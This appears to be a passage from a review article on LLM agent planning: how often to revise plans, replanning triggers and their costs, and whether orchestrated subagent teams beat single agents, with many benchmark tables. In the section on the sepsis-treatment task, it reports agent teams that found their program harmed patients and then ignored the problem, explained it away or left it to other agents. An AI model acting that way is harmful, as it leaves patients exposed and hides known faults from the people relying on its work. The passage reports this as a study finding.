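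| Benchmark | Model | Never revised | Revised after each subtask | Difference (points) | ReAct, no written plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 55.6 | 63.3 | +7.7 | 44.0 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 55.0 | 66.2 | +11.2 | 53.5 |
| | Gemma-4 | 51.5 | 55.0 | +3.5 | 11.2 |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4 | 4.8 | 5.3 | +0.5 | 5.8 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 3.6 | 3.2 | −0.4 | 4.2 |
| | Gemma-4 | 14.7 | 11.4 | −3.3 | 5.1 |
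| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek-V4 | 37.2 | 39.5 | +2.3 | 38.4 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 30.3 | 23.9 | −6.4 | 17.9 |
| | Gemma-4 | 24.7 | 17.0 | −7.7 | 12.7 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4 | 37.2 | 38.9 | +1.7 | 45.5 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 36.4 | 31.5 | −4.9 | 33.2 |
| | Gemma-4 | 29.0 | 36.4 | +7.4 | 31.8 |

Revising the plan at every step beat a fixed plan in seven of the 12 rows and scored an average of 1.0 point higher across all 12. Some of the differences are too small to mean much. For DeepSeek-V4, the differences outside ALFWorld are within the variation between runs, and for Gemma-4, the gap on ALFWorld is about five of 134 tasks.

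Even the plans that were never revised beat ReAct on ALFWorld, where Xu and colleagues had considered planning ahead impractical. This is possible because they specify much less in advance than a ReWOO plan does. A typical subtask is "locate the mug", and the executing agent still looks around and chooses each action after seeing the last result. In the vase example, a single subtask would cover the whole search. The experiment therefore compares a fixed list of subtasks with a revisable one, and in both cases the executing agents choose their actions step by step.

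The instructions also differed. The prompt for predefined plans told the agent it could ignore a subtask that didn't fit, but the prompt for sequential plans didn't. This probably helped the agents with predefined plans, so under equal instructions, revision might have a larger lead on ALFWorld and a smaller deficit on SWE-bench.

On SWE-bench, plans that were never revised did better than revised ones, but not because agents carried them out in full. With DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6, agents almost never finished the never-revised plans but still fixed 30% to 37% of the bugs, so they must have made most of those fixes without completing the plan.

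### Which features of the task matter?

The pattern may arise because revision helps when failures are visible. In ALFWorld, an agent that tries something impossible finds out immediately. In Oota and colleagues' version of SWE-bench, agents could search and edit code but couldn't run tests, so a wrong patch produced no error. After each subtask, the agent wrote a one-sentence summary of its edit, which would seldom give the replanner a reason to change the plan.

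This explains why revision might not help on SWE-bench, but not why it lowered the scores of Qwen3.6 and Gemma-4 by six to eight points. To cause that drop, the revisions would have to do harm, for instance by dropping a useful step or ending the run too early. The WebArena results don't fit this explanation well either. Agents there see the updated page after every action, yet revision helped Gemma-4 and hurt Qwen3.6.

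Visible failures help explain Otani and colleagues' results, since an on-demand planner responds to the same errors as a step-by-step planner. Gemini is the exception. With stricter tools, it lost 17.8 points on GraphQ when planning step by step and 7.8 with full plans, although both versions could see the errors.

Another possibility is that revision helps when the plan depends on facts the agent can learn only by acting. This fits ALFWorld, where the agent doesn't know in advance where anything is. Search plans, in which a judge picks among several attempts, also did well there with DeepSeek-V4, solving 91.8% of tasks. This fits the explanation too, because the attempts can look for the object in different places. When the same judge chose among three plain ReAct attempts, DeepSeek-V4 solved 52.6%, so extra attempts alone don't account for the result. With Gemma-4, however, search plans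 solved only 49.5%, fewer than either design in the table.

Otani and colleagues found no sign that step-by-step planning does better on database questions with long chains, even though each step needs the result of the one before. This suggests that missing facts don't fully explain the advantage of step-by-step planning. The results in these chains probably only fill in blanks. To find Instagram's parent company, an agent follows the same link whatever the answer turns out to be, so a placeholder in the plan is enough. In ALFWorld, however, an empty drawer changes what the agent should do next. Revising the plan should therefore help more when a missing fact determines which steps come next than when it only supplies a value for them.

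The same distinction may apply to SWE-bench. The planner sees the bug report but not the code, so it lacks many facts. But the prompt suggests steps that would suit almost any bug (find the function, read the code around it, make a small fix, check where else it matters), and a plan this general rarely needs revision.

Qwen3 gained 9.8 points on HotpotQA from step-by-step planning. If the gain came from facts that turned up along the way, it should have grown with the length of the chain, but it didn't. Repeated calls also can't explain the gain, because Qwen3 rarely made them under either design.

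Revision should also matter when the environment changes during the run, but neither study tests this. Otani and colleagues searched a copy of Wikipedia from October 2017, and the benchmark environments in the other study don't change in any important way unless the agent changes them.

The model seems to matter at least as much as any of these features, so a developer can't infer the right design from the type of task alone. DeepSeek-V4 did better with revision on all four of Oota and colleagues' benchmarks, though only slightly on some, whereas Qwen3.6 did better only on ALFWorld. In the other study, Gemini had by far the most trouble with step-by-step planning, and the other three models hardly did worse with it anywhere.

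### Compute, retries and static benchmarks

The designs in these experiments didn't use equal amounts of computation. Sequential plans involve one more model call after each subtask than predefined plans do. Oota and colleagues' other two kinds of plan use even more computation, because search plans involve about three complete attempts per task and hierarchical plans require many calls to split goals into subgoals. In 11 of the 12 rows, one of these two kinds beat both predefined and sequential plans. How the plan divides up the work and how many attempts the agent gets may therefore matter more than whether the agent can revise the plan.

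Different designs won on different benchmarks, so choosing a design for each task might work better than using one throughout. Oota and colleagues calculated the score an agent would get if it always picked a kind of plan that solved the task, whenever there was one. This perfect choice beat the best single kind by 3 to 24 points in the ten combinations of benchmark and model where they ran the full check.

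But a perfect choice among four kinds of plan also gives the agent four chances at each task. When the researchers ran the best single kind three times and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, the gap was between −2.5 and +2.7 points. For Gemma-4 on ALFWorld, it shrank from 24.1 points to 2.7. Most of the apparent benefit of matching the plan to the task therefore came from having more attempts.

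The models weren't good at choosing which kind of plan to use either. They succeeded no more often with their own choices than they would have with the same choices shuffled at random among the tasks.

On SWE-bench, a second attempt can raise success by as much as the largest differences between revised and unrevised plans. With a hierarchical plan, it raised DeepSeek-V4's success from 44.2% to 50.3% and Qwen3.6's from 33.0% to 42.0%. The comparison favors retries, since in real use something has to tell the agent which attempt succeeded. Still, if a full plan costs 40% as much as step-by-step planning, two attempts with a full plan would cost less than one attempt planned step by step.

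SWE-bench may favor fixed plans for another reason. In their survey, Chen and colleagues cite evidence that a substantial share of the reported solutions reflect weak tests or fixes that leaked into the training data. A model that has memorized the fix for a bug can plan it without reading the code, and is then unlikely to find anything during execution that requires a new plan.

All of these benchmarks contain fewer surprises than most real work. Otani and colleagues limit their conclusion to well-defined tasks with stable tools and expect step-by-step planning to remain useful where the agent has to explore. In Gaia2, where messages arrive during the run, systems that planned a team in advance and never changed it did far worse than a single ReAct agent. But those systems fixed both the team and the plan, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the lack of revision.

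## When should a plan be revised?

An agent should revise its plan when the benefit of a new plan is likely to outweigh the effort of making it. Experimental results on how often to revise are mixed. In a survival game, planning every four steps worked better than planning at every step, but on simulated navigation tasks, updating the plan at every step worked best. In a cooking game, agents that revised about three times per episode did about as well as agents that revised 60 to 93 times.

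### The costs on each side

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, define the benefit of a new plan as the improvement it brings in expected future reward, $V$:

$$A_{\text{plan}} = \mathbb{E}\left[V(\text{new plan}) - V(\text{old plan})\right]$$

This benefit tends to grow as the old plan ages, and it grows faster for detailed plans than for general ones. The agent should plan only if it exceeds the cost:

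$$C_{\text{plan}} = C_{\text{tokens}} + C_{\text{latency}} + C_{\text{noise}}, \qquad C_{\text{noise}} = k f (1 - Q)$$

Here $f$ is how often the agent plans, $Q$ is the average quality of its plans and $k$ is a constant. The noise term represents the harm from an agent repeatedly dropping one half-finished approach for another, and it is small if the plans are good. Paglieri and colleagues never calculate this term but use it to explain their results.

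Replanning can also take many tokens and a lot of time, because a request for a new plan usually includes the history of the run. Liu, You and colleagues (2026), in *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck*, measured both in simulated navigation. A replan took 2,847 tokens and 2.3 seconds with one agent, and 38,924 tokens and 29.7 seconds with eight agents, whose messages all went into the request. Such delays don't always affect success rates. On three other simulated tasks, every run succeeded even though 85.5% to 100% of the replans missed their deadline.

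If the world changes while an agent is replanning, the new plan may already be out of date when it is ready. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (2026) simulates this with updates that arrive at random, averaging $\lambda$ per second, while the agent spends $\delta$ seconds replanning. The chance that no update arrives during replanning is $e^{-\lambda\delta}$, or 14% for one update per second and a two-second delay. *Optimal Planning in a Dynamic World* (2026), which studies conventional search algorithms, describes the extreme case in which plans expire faster than the agent can compute them, so it may never leave its starting point.

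Revising a plan can also discard work that is still useful. In *Revisable by Design* (2026), the task changed partway through a run. Agents that started over wasted about 10 to 14 actions, while a method that kept whatever was still valid wasted about one. Other people and agents may also be relying on the old plan, so *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) proposes penalizing each revision by how far it departs from that plan.

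A simple model shows why an intermediate rate can do best. Suppose that a new plan costs as much as $c$ ordinary steps, that the plan goes stale with probability $p$ at each step, and that every step on a stale plan is wasted. An agent that replans every $k$ steps pays $c/k$ per step for planning. It follows a stale plan for about $k/2$ steps before correcting it, which costs $pk/2$ per step. The total is lowest at

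$$k^* = \sqrt{2c/p}$$

With $c = 2$ and $p = 0.05$, the best interval is about nine steps. If replanning takes little compute and plans go stale quickly ($c = 0.1$, $p = 0.2$), the agent should replan at every step. These numbers are illustrative, and the model assumes every new plan is good.

Revising the plan does not help on every task. On one easy navigation task, Liu and colleagues' agents succeeded in 53.3% of runs both with and without replanning. On a harder task, in which simulated robots pass a shoe, the agents never succeeded with a fixed plan.

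### Kinds of trigger

Suppose an agent has a six-step plan for a trip to a conference in May: register, read the program, find a hotel, book it, find a flight and book it. In step 2, the agent reads a program that lists a new date in June. When it revises the plan depends on what triggers a revision.

- *Every $k$ steps.* With $k = 5$, the agent replans after it has booked a hotel for the wrong month.
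- *On an error.* The trigger never fires if the hotel has rooms in May. Otani and colleagues used this kind for replanning on demand.
- *On completion of a subtask.* The agent replans after step 2 if that step ends a subtask, and otherwise perhaps only after booking the hotel. The sequential plans that Oota and colleagues tested work this way.
- *On a model's judgment.* A model that reviews every step could catch the problem at step 2 if it connects the new date with the plan. Magentic-One's progress checks are of this kind. The price is an extra judgment each time.
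- *On a contradiction.* The trigger fires at step 2, provided that the software has stored "the conference is in May" as an assumption and can compare it with the program.

A subagent's revision request is another way to start a revision, and it did better than regular check-ins in Feng and colleagues' tests.

Developers can also add a brake to any of these triggers. Liu and colleagues' controller, BRACE, allows a replan only if

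$$\text{trigger fired} \;\wedge\; \Delta \ge \delta \;\wedge\; \kappa \ge \omega$$

where $\Delta$ is the number of steps since the last replan and $\kappa$ the number since the plan last changed. The threshold $\delta$ prevents calls in quick succession (it is not the delay above), and $\omega$ gives a new plan time to work. Repeated failures can override both.

When a real robot arm had to pick up fruit, a single plan succeeded in 8% of attempts. Replanning without BRACE raised this to 24%, with 3.4 replans per attempt, and BRACE raised it to 40%, with 1.9. On the shoe task, replanning succeeded in 80% of runs with BRACE and in none without it. But BRACE also shortens the text that the planner reads, so better timing of replans may not account for the whole gain.

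### Every four steps or every step?

Paglieri and colleagues varied how often an agent planned in Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft in which the agent gathers resources, makes tools and fends off monsters. They ran Llama-3.3-70B 100 times at each planning rate. They also trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to decide when to plan. The smaller model first learned from 1,024 games played by the larger one, with plans at varied intervals. It then practiced the game through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns more reward.

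| Model | When it planned | Reward | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, no added training | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| | Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| 8B, examples and practice | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
| | When it chose | 0.387 | 1,714 |
| 8B, practice only | Never | 0.274 | 505 |
| | When it chose | 0.210 | 10,819 |

For the larger model, planning at every step used over three times as many tokens as planning every four steps and earned less, doing barely better than never planning. In a second environment, where the agent has to find a route through a partly hidden network, agents that planned at every step went straight back to the point they had just left more often than any others. This fits the idea that constant planning makes an agent change course too often. Agents that never planned also backtracked a lot.

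Paglieri and colleagues call the best intermediate rate a "Goldilocks" zone and describe it as a consistent trend. The results of their additional tests are more mixed. Without training, the 8B model did worse in Crafter the more it planned. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the network task with no plan or a single plan at the start.

The trained small model slightly outscored the large one while writing 85% fewer tokens. Telling models to plan only when necessary hadn't worked, because they tended to plan always or never. Practice without the examples made matters worse, as the last row shows. Even after training, a model acting as judge found a good reason for only 41% of the agent's new plans, up from 35% before the practice stage.

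In *PilotRL*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the opposite pattern on BabyAI, a set of tasks in which an agent moves around rooms, opens doors and picks up objects. They tested one trained 8B model at three rates.

| Plan updated | Score (%) | Steps taken |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 68.2 | 15.8 |
| Every 2 steps | 62.6 | 18.2 |
| Every 5 steps | 53.3 | 24.5 |

Updating the plan at every step beat updating it every five steps by 15 percentage points. It required about 16 plans per task instead of 5, but the agent needed almost nine fewer actions.

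Differences in training probably explain much of the disagreement. Lu and colleagues trained their model to update its plan at every step, so the longer intervals differed from what it was trained on. Paglieri and colleagues' 70B model was not trained for any particular replanning rate. Lu and colleagues also rewarded good plans during training, and their update rule changes only unfinished steps. Both should reduce the noise that makes frequent planning harmful.

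A step also covers different amounts of ground in the two environments. In BabyAI, one action can take the agent to a named object, while in Crafter a move covers a single square. Five BabyAI steps are about a third of an efficient run, and a plan can easily become outdated in that time.

The BabyAI score may exaggerate the difference. It combines task completion with efficiency, as judged by another model, so a longer route lowers the score even when the agent succeeds. To settle the question, researchers would need to train a separate agent for each rate and compare them in the same environment.

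### Revising when an assumption fails

*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula et al., 2026) tests a contradiction trigger in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The agent picks a skill, such as chopping or washing, and carries it out through many small actions. If its partner switches to the same job, the agent's plan is outdated even though none of its actions has failed.

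Their agent keeps a probability for each skill the partner might be using. It takes the most likely one, $\hat\psi$, and calculates how probable the partner's recent actions $a_l$ would be under that skill, given the history $\tau$:

$$\ell = \prod_l \pi(a_l \mid \tau, \hat\psi)$$

If $\ell$ falls below a threshold, the partner's behavior contradicts the estimate. The agent then drops its current skill and replans, but only if the estimate had been stable and confident and the agent hasn't replanned recently. It makes this check before updating the probabilities, because the update could fit the estimate to the unexpected behavior and hide the contradiction.

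Goel and colleagues compared this trigger with three others, giving the planner the same information each time. The table shows their results averaged over nine combinations of kitchen layout and partner group.

| Trigger | Reward | Replans per episode | Range of replans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 526 | 3 | 0.3–9.3 |
| Every 10 steps | 529 | 60 | 15–81 |
| Partner finishes a skill or holds a relevant item | 502 | 74 | 6–169 |
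| A model's judgment | 533 | 93 | 34–119 |

The gap in replans was widest in an open kitchen with partners who favored plating and washing, where the contradiction trigger used 2 replans per episode and the others used 43 to 169. Rewards there ranged from 1,480 to 1,533. The contradiction trigger had the highest reward in only three of the nine combinations, and in one of the other six its reward was 337, compared with 515 for replanning every ten steps. Rewards varied so much between episodes that these reward differences mean little, but the reduction in replans is clear. The replan counts probably include only interruptions, since the agent also has to choose a new skill whenever it finishes one.

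An agent can have the right information in its context and still fail to act on it. When Goel and colleagues turned off the interruptions but still gave the planner its estimate of the partner's skill, the average reward fell from 526 to 430. They also compared their agent with ProAgent, an earlier system that doesn't revise its beliefs during a run. In the open kitchens, both agents identified the partner's skill correctly about 78% of the time. Even when its estimate was right, ProAgent chose or continued an unsuitable skill at 41% of decision points, compared with 20% for the new agent.

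This trigger works in Overcooked because the partner's actions are visible and the researchers wrote the list of possible skills themselves. Most written plans leave their assumptions unstated. Software could check the preconditions in a formal plan, but these cover only the conditions the planner included.

### What one revision did on live websites

Aghzal and colleagues tested a single round of replanning with GPT-5-nano on their 104 website tasks. After the agent attempted a step, a model checked whether the step had succeeded, and repeated failure led to a new plan. This check agreed with a person's verdict in 41 of 50 cases. The table shows how closely the plans matched the human plans before and after replanning.

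| | Plain language, before (%) | After (%) | Formal, before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human steps matched exactly | 60.6 | 56.1 | 67.7 | 59.0 |
| Human steps missing | 4.2 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 14.5 |
| Model steps with no human counterpart | 29.4 | 35.0 | 15.4 | 15.4 |

Agents completed a larger share of the steps in the revised plans and succeeded at more tasks, even though these plans resembled the human plans less. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained very little.

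The instructions may explain part of the drop in resemblance. If the model judged the old plan salvageable, it had to list only the remaining steps, so steps the agent had already completed could count as missing. This could explain the rise from 2.2% to 14.5% for formal plans. There was no such rise for plain-language plans, perhaps because the model more often rewrote them from scratch.

The gain in completed steps may also reflect easier steps in the revised plan, because the rate is a share of the steps in the agent's own plan. The rise in task success is better evidence, but replanning also gave the agent more time on the site. Aghzal and colleagues didn't test a second attempt with the old plan, which would have separated the effect of the new plan from that of the extra time.

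Still, a revision shouldn't be judged by how closely it resembles a human plan, because the human plans leave out what might go wrong. A good revision often has to differ from them, for example by going through the ticket page when the menu for choosing a park won't respond. The comparison is more useful for a first plan, where it can reveal a missing requirement. Before any replanning, the formal plans were closer to the human ones and easier for agents to carry out.

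*What Is Your Agent's GPA?* offers an alternative that needs no human plan for comparison. It instructs a judge to find what prompted the revision, decide whether a change was justified, and assess whether the new plan corrects that problem. But the judge looks for the problem in the tool outputs, errors and observations that came before the revision, so it can miss a problem that left no sign there.

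### Failures that set off no trigger

Silent failures never set off an error trigger, and they can get past the other kinds of trigger too. In the conference example, suppose the agent reads an outdated copy of the program that still gives the May date. Every call succeeds, and the agent books the whole trip for the wrong month.

A planner that runs every five steps, or after each subtask, reads the same wrong date and keeps the plan unchanged. A model's judgment helps only if the model recognizes the bad result, which Kraishan's agents often failed to do. A contradiction trigger doesn't fire, because the stored assumption matches the outdated program.

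Replanning more often therefore does little to prevent these failures unless the agent also gets new evidence. Before paying for the hotel, the agent could check the date against a second source, such as the registration email. This takes one more call and can expose the error while the booking is still easy to avoid.

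## Do extra subagents, or copies of the same model, cope better with gaps in the plan?

A second agent can supply new evidence, for example by checking the conference date independently. But it also needs instructions, and those can leave something out too. In the largest controlled comparison, orchestrated teams did about as well on average as a single agent with a similar budget, though they did far better on financial research and far worse on tasks where each step depends on the last. The experiments below mostly count finished tasks, not gaps in the plan, so they bear on the question indirectly. (MAST's failure rates don't help here, because they come without a single-agent baseline.)

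### The 2025 dispute

In 2025, two AI companies gave developers opposite advice. Anthropic described its own orchestrator and subagents in *How we built our multi-agent research system*. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, cite that post as reporting large gains with many times the token use of a single agent. Cognition, which makes a coding agent, argued against such systems in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, saying that subagents act on unstated assumptions that may conflict.

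Suppose one subagent builds a booking form and another builds the calendar behind it, and neither assignment mentions time zones. The form might send local times to a calendar that expects UTC. Each part works when its subagent tests it, and the fault appears only when the two parts run together. A single agent could overlook time zones too, but it would still have the form's code in its context when it wrote the calendar.

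The case for subagents is that they can work in parallel, and that each can read through long search results without filling up the orchestrator's context. These advantages matter most when the parts of a job are separate. Two subagents writing the same program have to agree on much more than two researching different businesses, so the companies on either side of this debate could both be right about their own kind of work.

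### Single agents and teams on the same budget

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. It used up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and kept the tools, the prompts and the average number of reasoning tokens the same. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed by a single agent and by a team with an orchestrator.

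| Benchmark | Single agent | Orchestrated team | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9 | 63.1 | +28.2 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8 | 31.9 | +0.1 |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9 | 62.1 | −0.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2 | 50.6 | −1.6 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4 | 27.8 | −6.6 |
| PlanCraft (Minecraft crafting) | 56.8 | 28.2 | −28.6 |

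In financial analysis, subagents could separately examine a company's filings, news and operations. PlanCraft tasks had little work to divide. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone on the grid and crafted the wall. The team had one agent look up the recipe, another check the inventory and a third craft the wall, although all three could already see the inventory. Their messages to each other used up part of a fixed budget.

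Delegation added coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, which a single agent can't have. These occurred at a rate of 1.8% in orchestrated teams. But the same teams less often failed to use information that the run had already established (8.3%, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% at baseline). Kim and colleagues attribute this to the orchestrator combining the results.

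Extra copies did worse than a single agent when nothing compared their work. In one design, several agents worked separately and the software joined their outputs without checking them or taking a vote. They averaged 37.0% across the benchmarks, against 46.6% for a single agent. Kim and colleagues report that this design amplified errors 17.2 times, but that figure estimates extra work from token counts. The independent agents failed tasks about 1.2 times as often as a single agent. A majority vote might have done better.

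### A team that serves customers

Kim and colleagues also derived a rule of thumb that extra agents help when a single agent solves less than about 45% of tasks and hurt when it solves more. Yang and Shi tested this rule in customer service, where a simulated customer supplies information one message at a time. An orchestrator talked to the customer, a database agent looked up and changed records, and an adviser interpreted company policy. All three ran on the same model.

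Yang and Shi compared a team of agents with a single agent across 13 combinations of model and business area that passed their basic checks. The team did worse in 12 of them and tied in the other. Overall, the team succeeded in 39% of conversations and the single agent in 70%.

Much of this loss came from the limit on how much the team could write. The limit was four times the length of a fairly long single-agent conversation, but the team still reached it in 34% of conversations. Yang and Shi removed the limit in the three combinations where the single agent was weakest and the rule gave the team its best chance. They also tested a single agent that planned and reviewed each action as the team did, but in one context and under the team's limit. The table shows the percentage of conversations that succeeded.

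| Area and model | Single agent | Single agent with planning and review | Team | Team without a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 34.0 | 36.0 | 12.0 | 34.7 |
| Telecom, GPT-5-nano | 32.7 | 27.3 | 19.3 | 22.7 |
| Airline, GPT-5-nano | 42.7 | 45.3 | 45.3 | 44.0 |

Even with no budget limit, the team never clearly beat the single agent. In telecom, one agent that planned and reviewed in a single context did better than the team on the same budget, so the extra planning can't explain the whole loss. The rest of the loss came either from dividing the work or from this team's orchestrator being unable to see the tool definitions, which only the database agent could see.

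The division was supposed to prevent wrong changes to customers' records. Across all 13 combinations, the number of conversations that failed because of such a change fell from 55 to 43, a drop that could be due to chance. The number in which the agent never made a change it should have made rose from 126 to 268, not counting conversations that ran out of budget.

### When the agent decides whether to delegate

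In these experiments, the researchers decided how to divide the work. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) left that decision to the main agent in *MS-Eval*. They also wrote a reference delegation plan for each of 166 workplace tasks, such as compiling course records or preparing a literature survey. Of these plans, 89 use subagents and 77 do not.

They first tested four versions of the system with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. One had general-purpose subagents, and another had specialists, such as a financial analyst. The other two also had general-purpose subagents, but one had to call a planner before doing anything else, and the other received the reference plan. The cost column is derived from their scores and covers only tasks that the agent delegated and solved.

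| Version | Delegated where the reference plan didn't (%) | Failed to delegate where it did (%) | Cost relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| General subagents | 9.0 | 52.8 | 2.2 times |
| Specialists | 57.1 | 16.8 | 2.0 times |
| Compulsory planning first | 61.0 | 15.7 | 2.4 times |
| Reference plan supplied | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.2 times |

Compulsory planning raised unneeded delegation from 9% to 61%. The planner's job included deciding what to delegate, which probably made delegation seem expected. Specialists had nearly the same effect without compulsory planning, so the problem isn't limited to planning first. The researchers counted delegation as "unneeded" if their own plan for the task had no subagents, and they didn't measure whether each such delegation did harm.

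Even with the reference plan, the agent solved delegated tasks about as often as a single agent did. It needed about 13% fewer sequential steps because subagents worked in parallel, but it cost over three times as much. So poor decisions about when to delegate don't explain why subagents failed to raise this model's accuracy.

Ding and colleagues then ran eight models with the specialists and compared each with the same model working alone.

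| Model | Tasks solved only with subagents available | Tasks solved only by the single agent | Change in success (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 26 | 9 | +10.2 |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 20 | 3 | +10.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 16 | 9 | +4.2 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 26 | 20 | +3.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 7 | 5 | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 11 | 11 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 22 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 | 45 | −21.7 |

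With subagents, five of the six open models gained accuracy, while both closed models lost accuracy and cost more to run, an extra $4.20 per task for GPT-5.6 Sol. Ding and colleagues recommend subagents for most open models and a single agent for closed ones, but only the changes for Kimi-K3, Qwen-3.8-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol are too large to attribute easily to chance. Two closed models are also weak evidence for a general rule. All the models ran in Kimi-Code, which is made by Kimi-K3's developer. They used default settings, which meant maximum reasoning for Kimi-K3 and medium for GPT-5.6 Sol.

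MiniMax-M3 solved 24 of its 26 new tasks without delegating anything, so those gains didn't come from subagents. Other gains may have come from the extra context and steps, since each subagent had its own context and 100-step limit. Kimi-K3 reached that limit on one task when it worked alone, but finished the task when it could divide the reading among subagents. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) warns that a gain can't be attributed to coordination if the agents being compared also had access to different information, and that objection applies here.

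The most direct evidence about unplanned conditions comes from individual runs, and it is mixed. In one task, GLM-5.3 ran into repeated errors from Notion, a note-taking service. A dedicated subagent worked through them more efficiently than the single agent had and kept the error messages out of the main agent's context. With Qwen-3.8-Max, subagents that checked and repaired the work account for 7 of the 20 newly solved tasks.

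With GPT-5.6 Sol, errors that passed unchecked from one agent to the next account for 33 of the 45 lost tasks. In a task about teaching assistants' workloads, a data-analysis subagent stopped after a few steps and returned an incomplete summary. The subagents that wrote the spreadsheet and the emails relied on it. The single agent solved the task in 21 steps, while the team failed after 41.

### Problems that belong to nobody

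A plan can assign every part of a job without covering the job as a whole. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied this with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient within $1,000, but no program could do both on the study's data. The experiment therefore measures which goal the agents sacrificed, not how they handled a surprise.

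With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but at most 5 with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1. On a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A more capable model therefore doesn't reliably make a team safer or less safe.

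Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the gap largely to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the complete program less often than single agents did, and when they found that it harmed patients, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent. In the sepsis task, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams after adjusting for the model. Adjusting also for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it reduced the difference to 3.9 points.

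That statistical link is strong, but the model that produced the labels had access to each run's final result, which could have influenced its labeling. In the recommender task, the same behaviors consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

Asking agents to review each other's work didn't reliably close the gap, and neither did a group chat. In the sepsis task, telling every programmer that it was responsible for safety wasn't enough either, nor was requiring programmers to report concerns to the manager. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better, though results varied by model. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager.

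Reporting upward helped in Feng and colleagues' system, where a subagent usually sent a request because something had affected its own task. In the sepsis teams, however, a programmer could finish its own part without trouble, and the problem appeared only if someone ran the parts together. A channel for requests can't help with that kind of fault if no agent has the job of finding it.

### Pairing planners with executors

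If an executing agent runs on the same model as the planner, it might guess better what the planner meant. Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026), in *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, tested all nine planner-executor pairings of three models on 158 WebArena tasks, each of which an agent without a separate plan had failed in all 25 attempts. The planner wrote one plan from the goal and a screenshot of the first page, and never revised it. The executor could then take up to 30 actions.

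Each pair attempted every task five times with each of four plan formats, such as a checklist or a list of subgoals. The first figure in each cell below is the percentage of tasks the pair solved at least once in five attempts. The second is the percentage of all attempts that succeeded, calculated from the published results. Both are averages over the four formats.

| Planner | Executor: GPT-4.1-mini | Executor: Qwen2.5-VL | Executor: Gemini 2.5 Flash |
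|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4.8 / 2.3 | 5.7 / 2.1 | 9.0 / 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4 / 2.2 | 3.7 / 2.7 | 7.3 / 4.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1 / 2.4 | 4.3 / 1.6 | 7.3 / 4.1 |

Zambrano and colleagues conclude that mixed pairs generally do better, and the share of tasks solved at least once supports this. For each executor, planning with the same model gave the lowest share or tied for the lowest. But this measure favors pairs whose successes are spread over many tasks. Across all attempts, Qwen did best with its own plans, and the choice of planner made little difference for the other two executors. These differences are small, since one percentage point in the share of tasks solved at least once is fewer than two tasks.

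The choice of executor mattered much more than whether it was the same model as the planner. Gemini succeeded in about 4% of attempts whichever model wrote the plan, while the other executors succeeded in 1.6% to 2.7%. Kim and colleagues found something similar in web research, where teams with a weaker orchestrator and strong subagents beat teams with a strong orchestrator and weaker subagents in all three model families. With Anthropic's models, a weak orchestrator with strong subagents also beat a team of only strong models, by 42% to 32%. On average, though, orchestrated teams that mixed models scored 12.6 points below teams that used only the stronger model.

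These experiments show no sign of a general advantage for same-model pairs, but they don't test gap-filling directly. A direct test would compare what the executor did at a gap with what the planner would have chosen there. A shared model might improve the executor's choices at gaps without raising a success rate that depends mostly on how well the executor can use a website.

### The same model with a different context

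There is a simple reason to expect little from a shared model. If an orchestrator and a subagent share the model $\pi$ but have different contexts, $c_O$ and $c_S$, they choose their actions from

$$\pi(a \mid c_O) \quad \text{and} \quad \pi(a \mid c_S)$$

When copies of the same model fill a gap in the plan, their choices can differ as much as their contexts do. Suppose a user tells the orchestrator to avoid overnight flights, and the orchestrator asks a subagent to book "a flight to the conference". The daytime flights are full. The orchestrator would look at the day before, but the subagent, which never received the preference, books the overnight flight. Both run on the same model, so they share general knowledge and habits and may well agree on which airport is closest, but the subagent still doesn't know what the user said.

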